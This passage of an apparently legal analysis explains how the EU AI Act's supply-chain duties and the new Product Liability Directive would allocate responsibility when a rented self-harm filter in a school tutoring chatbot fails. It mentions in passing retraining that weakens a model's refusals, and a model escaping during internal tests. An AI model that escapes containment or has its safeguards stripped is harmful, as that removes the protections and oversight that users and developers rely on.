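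A self-harm filter seems to qualify because its purpose is to protect people from injury, but a filter that keeps swear words out of a shopping assistant does not. The filter company has some influence over whether its product qualifies, since intended purpose depends on the company's own documents. The amended Act excludes systems used only for convenience, user assistance or similar purposes unrelated to safety, so the company might describe its filter as a way to improve "user experience". However the company describes it, a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety.

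People who rely on a smoke alarm are less safe when it fails, even though the alarm does not cause fires. For the same reason, the filter company would have a weak argument if it replied that a missed message leaves a pupil in the same danger as before.

Even if the filter meets the definition, it would normally be high-risk only if it were a safety component of a regulated product that needs an independent assessment, and an online tutor is not such a product. Annex III mentions safety components only for critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity. A self-harm filter would be much more likely to count as high-risk in a therapy app that qualifies as a medical device.

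A toy such as the Kumma bear is a closer case, since toys are on the list of regulated products. If the law required an independent assessment of the bear and its filter were a safety component, the toy company would count as the filter's provider and be responsible for it. Under the amendment, an assessment required only because the toy's radio might cause interference would not meet the first condition.

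### What the amendment changed, and the new fines

| Subject | Before July 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Help for a new provider | Necessary information, technical access and assistance | The same, with documentation, failure modes and test access named |
| Opting out | The text mentioned only the duty to hand over documentation | It also mentions the duty to cooperate |
| Written agreements | AI systems, tools, services, components and processes | AI models as well |
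| Breaches of paragraphs 2 and 4 | Not on the Act's list of offences with set maximum fines | On that list |

MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reports that parliamentary officials had agreed to extend the cooperation duties to general-purpose model makers and to penalise breaches. The fines are a bigger change than the extension, which mainly clarifies that the duties cover models, since a model could already have counted as a component.

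The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties*. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies. A filter company in that category with a turnover of €24 million could therefore be fined up to €720,000, while a supplier with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. Member states set the detailed rules on penalties. Nobody can breach Article 25 until it starts to apply.

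The new entry may not cover every supplier. It covers the obligations of "providers and operators" under Article 25, and the Act's definition of operator includes deployers, importers, distributors and product manufacturers but does not mention suppliers of components or services. The filter company is probably covered because its classifier is itself an AI system. A company that only sells training data or rents out computers could argue that it is neither a provider nor an operator, even though paragraph 4 plainly requires it to make an agreement.

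### Direct agreements or a chain of them

Paragraph 4 seems to assume that a provider knows its suppliers. The school in the example has a contract with the school-software firm and has never heard of the filter company. This is the accountability horizon described by Cobbe and colleagues. It also limits the filter company, which does not know that anyone is using its product in examinations.

Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, wrote his paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. He compares two ways of getting information to the provider. Under direct sharing, the school would make a separate agreement with each supplier. Under chain-based sharing, the school would deal with the school-software firm, which would get the necessary information from the filter company, the model maker and the cloud company.

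Schnurr accepts that the wording of paragraph 4 points towards direct agreements but recommends the chain. If 50 schools used the same tutor for marking, direct sharing would require 200 agreements, one between each school and each of the four companies. The chain would require 53, with 50 between the schools and the firm and three between the firm and its suppliers.

Each company in the chain may omit or misunderstand information before passing it on, and one company's refusal to share it can cut off every company after it. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25 barely covers duties between two suppliers further up the chain, and asks for official guidance.

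Some suppliers may be impossible to identify in advance. For example, a marking assistant might search the web to check a date in a history essay, and the search company would unknowingly become part of a high-risk system for a few seconds. It is hardly practical for a provider to sign a written agreement with every such service. Schnurr would therefore limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system.

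He would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses, for example in their terms of service. A supplier could not rely on such an exclusion if it had a contract concerning the high-risk system and had knowingly accepted that use. A filter company, for instance, could not advertise to examination boards and also exclude examinations in its terms.

CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft provided support or input for this series of papers. The paper states that they bear no responsibility for its contents and that the views are the author's own. But Microsoft sells models, hosting and content filters, and such a supplier would benefit from a rule that let it avoid the duty by adding a sentence to its standard terms.

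The text of the Act also gives less support for this exclusion than for the chain, because only paragraph 2 contains an opt-out. Legislators kept this difference when they rewrote parts of both paragraphs, in amendments that the EU formally adopted after Schnurr wrote in June 2026. This suggests they did not want component suppliers to have the same opt-out, although a court might still hold that a supplier cannot owe an agreement to a customer that broke the supplier's terms.

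Teichmann (2026) argues in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that duties should instead follow control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Those who design and train general-purpose models should therefore have duties of transparency and safety from the outset, while firms that adapt or use the models should manage the risks of each use. On this view, a model maker is responsible whether or not it has a contract with the school.

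Teichmann's principles work better than Schnurr's chain for deciding what a supplier should do before it sells anything, because a model maker can test for common dangers without knowing every customer. They are less helpful to a school that needs an error rate and doesn't know whom to ask, while Schnurr's chain at least gives the school one company to contact. A sensible combination would pass information along the chain but still hold a supplier to its duty when it knows, or could easily find out, that customers are using its product in a high-risk system.

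### Separate duties for makers of general-purpose models

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the Act has required the maker of a general-purpose model to give firms that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. This applies even when the finished product is not high-risk, so the school-software firm can ask for the model's documentation even if its chatbot only teaches algebra.

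The firm has no similar right under the Act to information about a specialised self-harm filter, because the filter is not a general-purpose model and Article 25(4) does not apply to an ordinary tutor. The supplier of the main protection for a distressed pupil may therefore owe the firm less information than the supplier of the model does.

Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks to society, and report serious incidents to the Commission. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. If a model outside this group has a free and open licence, its maker does not have to supply documentation to firms that build on it.

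The Commission enforces these rules and has been able to impose fines since August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. When several companies supply parts of an application, different authorities can end up supervising them. The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. A national authority would normally supervise the school-software firm, while the Commission would deal with its model maker. The two authorities would have to share information to find out why a model and a filter had failed together.

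### When changing a model makes a firm its provider

A firm that trains someone else's model further can become the provider of a new general-purpose model. Teichmann calls for clearer guidance on when this happens, but the Commission's July 2025 guidelines already give a rule of thumb. The firm becomes the new model's provider if its additional training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model.

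Suppose the original maker trained its model on 15 trillion *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. If each token takes the same amount of computing, the school-software firm would reach the threshold after training the model on 5 trillion more. Training it on 10,000 tutoring conversations of 1,000 tokens each would use 10 million tokens, or 1/500,000 of the threshold. Few firms that adapt a model will become its provider, and those that do need to document only their own changes.

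The rule spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of danger. A short round of training can weaken a model's refusals while using far less computing power than the threshold. The school-software firm would still be the provider of the chatbot itself. If the chatbot marked examinations, the high-risk rules would require the firm to deal with the weakened refusals, but those rules would not apply if it remained an ordinary tutor.

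### Guidelines and model contract terms

Small providers would benefit from standard terms, since few schools could negotiate an agreement with a large model maker. Article 25 allows the AI Office to develop voluntary model contract terms, which it must publish free of charge. It does not appear to have published any, and Schnurr still treated them as a future possibility in June 2026. Legislators added AI models to the duty itself but not to the sentence about model contract terms, which mentions tools, services, components and processes.

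The Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25, but these do not appear to be available yet either. The Commission stated in its proposal for the amendments that further guidance was in preparation. The most useful guidance would settle whether information may pass along the supply chain, whether a component supplier can exclude high-risk uses, and what counts as telling a customer about a failure mode.

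Until then, the school-software firm could use its next contract with the filter company to ask for the items in Schnurr's proposals, including error rates, version numbers and notice of updates, but it cannot yet insist on them as a legal duty.

### Products outside the high-risk rules

Of the AI products in the earlier cases, only Workday's software for screening job applicants clearly matches an entry in Annex III. The list does not include answering customers' questions, as Air Canada's and Aesthetify's chatbots did, generating images, as Copilot Designer did, or offering companionship, as Character.AI did. An AI system that affects a vulnerable person for hours a day can therefore face fewer rules than one that ranks job applications.

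Other parts of the Act do apply to such products. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026). The law firm Covington notes that this rule covers both AI companions and ordinary chatbots. The provider would have to make sure the fifteen-year-old knows her tutor is a machine, but the rule does not require the tutor to recognise that she may be in danger.

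The amendment also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems made for this purpose, as well as systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and whose provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. Legislators had in mind measures such as content filters and trained refusals. A company that sells an image generator with a rented filter must therefore make sure its protection is adequate, even though the product is not high-risk. There is no equivalent rule for chatbots that encourage self-harm.

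### Complaints without compensation

A pupil who receives a wrong mark can complain to the authority that supervises the system. If the school relied on the high-risk chatbot for a decision that significantly affected her, she can also ask the school to explain the chatbot's role. The school's answer will depend on what its suppliers have disclosed. For example, if the filter company never provided its logs, the school may be unable to tell her that a filter blocked half of her essay.

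The Act gives a harmed pupil no general right to compensation. Its fines go to public funds, and those the AI Office collects go into the EU budget. To seek compensation, the pupil has to claim under other laws, such as national negligence law or the EU's rules on defective products. A breach of Article 25 may help to show that a company acted carelessly.

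## The EU Product Liability Directive: compensation when a component fails

The EU's rules on defective products, which an injured pupil can use to claim compensation, change on 9 December 2026. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) keeps the strict liability of the 1985 directive it replaces, so a victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. It also makes clear that software is a product, and lets a victim claim the whole loss from either the company that made the product or the one that supplied a defective part.

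### Dates and national laws

The new rules cover products that a company first puts on the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text applied them to products launched after 9 December and kept the old law only for products launched before that date, so neither directive covered a product launched on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed that gap in May.

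A directive takes effect through national laws, and many member states are late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm alert, found that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished adopting theirs. Another twelve states had drafts, and the firm knew of no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany passed its law on 8 October and that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. At least four states have therefore passed their laws, and others may have done so since the summer. Until a state passes its law, a victim there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

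Products already on the market remain subject to the old rules, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. But the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, even if the modification is a software update. A change like Tessa's would probably count as substantial. Retuning a filter probably wouldn't, unless it changed the product in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen and made it more dangerous.

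### Is a rented filter a component?

Under the directive, a *component* is any tangible or intangible item that someone integrates into a product or connects to it. The term includes a *related service*, meaning a digital service that the product needs to perform at least one of its functions. Neither definition mentions content filters, and the rules are too new for a court to have applied them to one.

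One way a court could conclude that a rented filter is a component is to treat the classifier as software. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, software is a product even when customers use it online by subscription, so it doesn't matter that the classifier runs on the filter company's computers. How much the tutoring chatbot depends on the filter doesn't matter either, as long as the two are connected.

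Alternatively, the court could decide that the filter company is selling its scores as a service. The filter would then be a component only if the chatbot lost a function without it. This is easy to show if the chatbot's code holds back every reply until a score arrives. It is harder if the school may switch the filter off, because the chatbot explains algebra just as well without it. But the definition requires the loss of only one function, and noticing a pupil in distress is a function if the school-software firm offers it. The directive's examples of a related service include live traffic data for a navigation system, which could presumably still plan a route without the data.

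A product's manufacturer is liable for a defective component only if the component was within its control. The manufacturer has control if it builds the component in, agrees to someone else doing so, or presents the component as part of its product. Making a connection technically possible or recommending certain brands is not enough.

| Arrangement | Related service? | Within the school-software firm's control? | Who is liable if the filter is defective |
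|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot cannot reply without a score | Yes | Yes | The firm and the filter company |
| The firm includes a filter that the school may switch off | Probably, if the firm offers distress detection | Yes | The firm and the filter company |
| The school connects a filter of its own choice | Possibly | No, if the firm only made this possible | The filter company, if the filter is itself a product |

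As the last row shows, a pupil can sue the filter's maker as the manufacturer of a product if the filter is separate software, but the directive does not cover a standalone service.

If the school switches off a filter that works properly, the filter company has a good defence. The chatbot firm could still be liable if a court decided that a chatbot for teenagers should not let one careless click remove its main protection. The school's mistake would not reduce what the firm owed the pupil, because the directive does not let the manufacturer of a defective product pay less when a third party contributed to the damage.

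The language model is a component for the same reasons as the filter. Rented computers also fit the literal definition of a related service, since the chatbot cannot run without them. The directive's exception for internet access does not mention hosting. A pupil would still have to show that the hosting was defective, which would be difficult if the computers only ran what the firm put on them.

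Suppliers may argue that a chatbot's advice is information, because the directive's recitals exclude information, including the contents of e-books, from the definition of a product. This argument is weaker for a missed warning, because the pupil is complaining about what the filter failed to do. In the Character.AI case, Judge Conway similarly distinguished an app's design from the ideas it expressed.

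### Other possible defendants

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, becomes liable as a manufacturer. A reseller that retrained the tutoring chatbot's model so that it refused fewer requests would be liable on this basis, unless it proved that the harm came from a part of the chatbot that the retraining had not affected.

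If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If no responsible company in the EU can be identified, the victim can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. The distributor is liable if it does neither within a month. An American filter company that sells directly over the internet may have no importer, so a family might find it easier to sue a European school-software firm.

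The directive exempts volunteers who publish free and open-source software outside any business. A firm that builds a volunteer's filter into a commercial product is still liable for the filter's defects and must pay any compensation alone.

### A claim, step by step

Suppose the fifteen-year-old writes plainly in a message that she is going to hurt herself. The self-harm filter scores the message 0.05, nobody receives an alert, and she seriously injures herself that night. Treatment, therapy and lost future earnings come to €500,000.

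She can claim because she is a natural person. Her parents may also be able to claim for their own losses if national law allows it. A company or school cannot claim, but an insurer that has paid for her treatment may be able to take over that part of her claim.

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property not used only for work, and the loss of private data. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. The recitals require medical certification and an effect on the victim's general state of health, so depression diagnosed and treated by a doctor would count, but a few sleepless nights would not. According to Covington (2025, updated August 2026), the Dutch draft does not expressly require medical recognition. National law decides whether victims receive compensation for pain and suffering.

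She must next prove that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. The court considers how the company presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, and the particular needs of its intended users, here teenagers. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court must also consider any failure to do so. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm.

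A self-harm filter fits this description well, but the public may not expect it to catch every message. If the filter gives a plain statement of intent to self-harm a score of 0.05, that is strong evidence of a defect. The same score is much weaker evidence if the message was "I can't do this any more", typed in the middle of an algebra problem. A defective filter would still be defective if the company had warned customers that it makes mistakes. However, the pupil could not prove a defect merely by showing that a later version would have scored the message 0.9.

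To win against the filter company, she must also show that the defective filter made the whole chatbot defective. But if the filter and the model each meet a reasonable standard and often miss the same messages, a court could find the chatbot defective but neither part defective. Only the school-software firm would then be liable, as under the US component rule.

### Getting the evidence

The family needs the filter's score, threshold, version and test results, all of which the companies hold. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. A screenshot of the message, the lack of an alert and a medical report might be enough. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees them. It can also require the company to present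 technical evidence in an understandable form.

These orders apply to defendants, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. This gives the family a reason to sue the filter company as well as the firm, if the family knows the filter company exists. The usual three-year limit for starting a case begins only when the victim knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the identity of the liable company. A family that learns the filter company's name only from the firm's documents may still have time to sue it. But the right to compensation generally ends ten years after the product went on the market.

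### When a court may presume a defect or its effect

The family has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but a court must presume some of this in certain situations. It presumes a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use.

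The recitals add that a product counts as breaking such a rule if it lacks a logging function that the law requires. The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, and an ordinary tutoring chatbot isn't one. A firm that kept no logs for such a chatbot might therefore avoid this presumption, and it would have no logs to disclose.

The presumption for difficult cases would help the family most. A court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant meets two conditions. She must face "excessive difficulties" in proving them despite disclosure, especially because the case is technically complex, and she must show that what she cannot prove is at least likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology and state that a claimant need not explain how an AI system's characteristics make her case hard to prove. The defendant can rebut any of these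 presumptions.

The Directive also has a simpler presumption of causation. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such a defect typically causes damage of that kind. This may suit a battery that catches fire better than a filter that misses a message about self-harm, since self-harm usually has several causes and the filter company did not create the danger.

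The companies' strongest argument may be that an alert would not have prevented the injury. If the firm and the school had nobody on duty at 11 p.m., a score of 0.9 would have produced an alert that nobody read until morning. The filter would then probably not have caused the injury, even if it was defective. But the family could argue that the chatbot itself was defective because it accepted messages at night, when no one was there to respond to an alert. The firm would have to answer that claim without the filter company.

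Member states may apply these presumptions differently. Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties" in their proposals, according to Reed Smith, and courts may have to decide whether the directive permits that.

### Who pays the €500,000

If the court finds both companies liable, the directive makes them jointly and severally liable. The family can collect all €500,000 from the school-software firm, which can then seek a contribution from the filter company under national law. If a court puts 40% of the responsibility on the filter company, its share is €200,000 and the school-software firm's is €300,000.

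Under Article 12, a company that builds another's software into its product loses its right of recourse against the software's maker if it waived that right in their contract and the maker was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market. This broadly means the maker had fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. A subsidiary of a large group doesn't qualify, because the size test includes linked companies.

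The waiver protects the filter company only from claims by the firm. If the family sues the filter company instead, the filter company has to pay the full €500,000 and can then recover €300,000 from the firm. The final division can therefore depend on whom the family sues. The table covers the case where the firm has not promised to indemnify the filter company, and it includes a €24,000 liability cap for comparison.

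| Contract between the two companies | If the family collects from the firm | If the family collects from the filter company |
|---|---|---|
| No waiver or cap | Firm €300,000; filter company €200,000 | Firm €300,000; filter company €200,000 |
| Valid waiver | Firm €500,000; filter company €0 | Firm €300,000; filter company €200,000 |
| Valid cap of €24,000 | Firm €476,000; filter company €24,000 | Firm €300,000; filter company €200,000 |

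It is less certain whether a large supplier can rely on a cap like the one in the last row. The directive expressly allows waivers for small software makers, so a firm could argue that larger ones cannot limit recourse by contract. But the directive also leaves recourse to national law. Covington reports that the German and Slovak drafts left out the waiver rule, and the German government said existing contract law made it unnecessary. On that view, ordinary contract law would still determine whether a cap between businesses is valid.

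Article 15 prevents a company from limiting its liability to an injured person by contract, and it prevents states from capping that liability. The pupil's claim would therefore not be limited even if her parents had clicked "I agree" on terms that limited the firm's liability to the price of a subscription. The companies can still agree on how to divide the loss between themselves. If they could also exclude their liability to the victim, every supplier would have a reason to do so in its terms, and strict liability would have little practical effect.

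If the firm were bankrupt, joint liability would help the family only if a supplier's component was also defective, because otherwise there would be no second company to pay. The directive allows states to set up compensation schemes for victims in this position but does not require them to.

### Defences

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software or a related service that the manufacturer still controls, including an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. The filter company therefore could not escape liability for a bad update by proving that the original classifier worked well.

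A component maker has its own defence if the defect came from the product's design or from the product manufacturer's instructions. The filter company could use this defence if the school-software firm had set the threshold too high, but its case would be weaker if the filter company had recommended that threshold for schools.

The *development risk defence* applies when nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so a small firm cannot defend itself by saying it had not read the research. A filter company would struggle to use the defence for bias against words such as "gay", because Hartmann and colleagues reported that bias in 2025. Most states whose plans are known have kept the defence, but Finland has long excluded it and plans to keep doing so.

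A court may reduce compensation if the victim's own fault contributed to the harm, for example if she carelessly failed to install a safety update. A court would find it hard to treat a distressed teenager's choice of words as that kind of fault.

### Losses outside the directive

The directive does not cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination on their own. Jake Moffatt could not have used it to recover the extra cost of an Air Canada ticket, and Derek Mobley could not have used it to challenge Workday's rejections. A rejected applicant who developed medically recognised depression might try to claim, but would have to show that the software lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. The directive would exclude Delta's lost revenue on two separate grounds: the loss was financial, and Delta is a company. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a business that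 sells an AI agent (software that carries out tasks for its user) under its own brand is strictly liable for injuries, but not for money the agent loses.

Victims can still bring such claims under contract law, data-protection law or national negligence rules, but in a negligence case they do not get the directive's presumptions.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make some of those negligence claims easier. It would have let courts order a company that supplied or used a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence, in some cases before a lawsuit began. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a duty of care, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output or its failure to produce an output. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only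 if causation was excessively difficult to prove.

The proposal would have covered every kind of loss that national negligence law compensates, including discrimination and financial loss, and businesses could have claimed too. A rejected job applicant in Europe could have used it to seek evidence from the employer and the software company. In the tutoring example, it might have helped the girl's family sue the school, which the Product Liability Directive normally doesn't reach because the school did not make the chatbot. But the family would first have had to prove that the school was careless, for instance by failing to answer alerts as it had promised.

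The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules that would make AI companies liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provided a full set of rules.

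Supporters of a new liability law left out that the Product Liability Directive already treats AI companies like other manufacturers when their products injure people, so a new law would mainly be useful for other losses and other defendants. Opponents left out that the AI Act gives victims no general right to compensation, so it cannot replace a liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, identified a clearer gap when she asked for rules that cover testing and development. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it never put the product on the market or into service. That could exclude harm from a model that escapes during a company's internal tests. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also raises this concern.

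### What industry and consumer groups think

The Federation of German Industries (BDI, 2026) argues that the new product liability rules tilt a balanced system against industry and invite abusive lawsuits. It wants courts to interpret the rules narrowly and protect trade secrets better. GDV, the German insurers' association, says insurers expect more lawsuits, and longer and more complicated ones, mainly because the rules contain so many undefined terms. They also expect higher costs for the companies they insure.

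The insurers' complaint about vague terms is convincing, since companies won't know what counts as an "excessive" difficulty until courts have decided some cases. The fear of abusive lawsuits is less convincing, because a claimant must show a plausible case before seeing any documents. Even when a defect or causal link is excessively difficult to prove, the claimant must show that it is likely before a court will presume it.

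BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, had campaigned for a stronger rule under which companies would bear the burden of proof from the start. It also criticised the proposed AI Liability Directive because consumers would still have had to prove fault. In *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), by contrast, Germany's governing parties presented the country's new product liability law as one of a series of improvements in consumer protection.

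Reversing the burden of proof would help a family that cannot afford an expert to study a classifier. It would also require a filter company to prove its product was sound whenever a pupil came to harm after using a chatbot with that filter, even if she had typed nothing the filter could have caught. The directive's compromise is fairer to suppliers, but it works only if families can afford to take a case to the disclosure stage.
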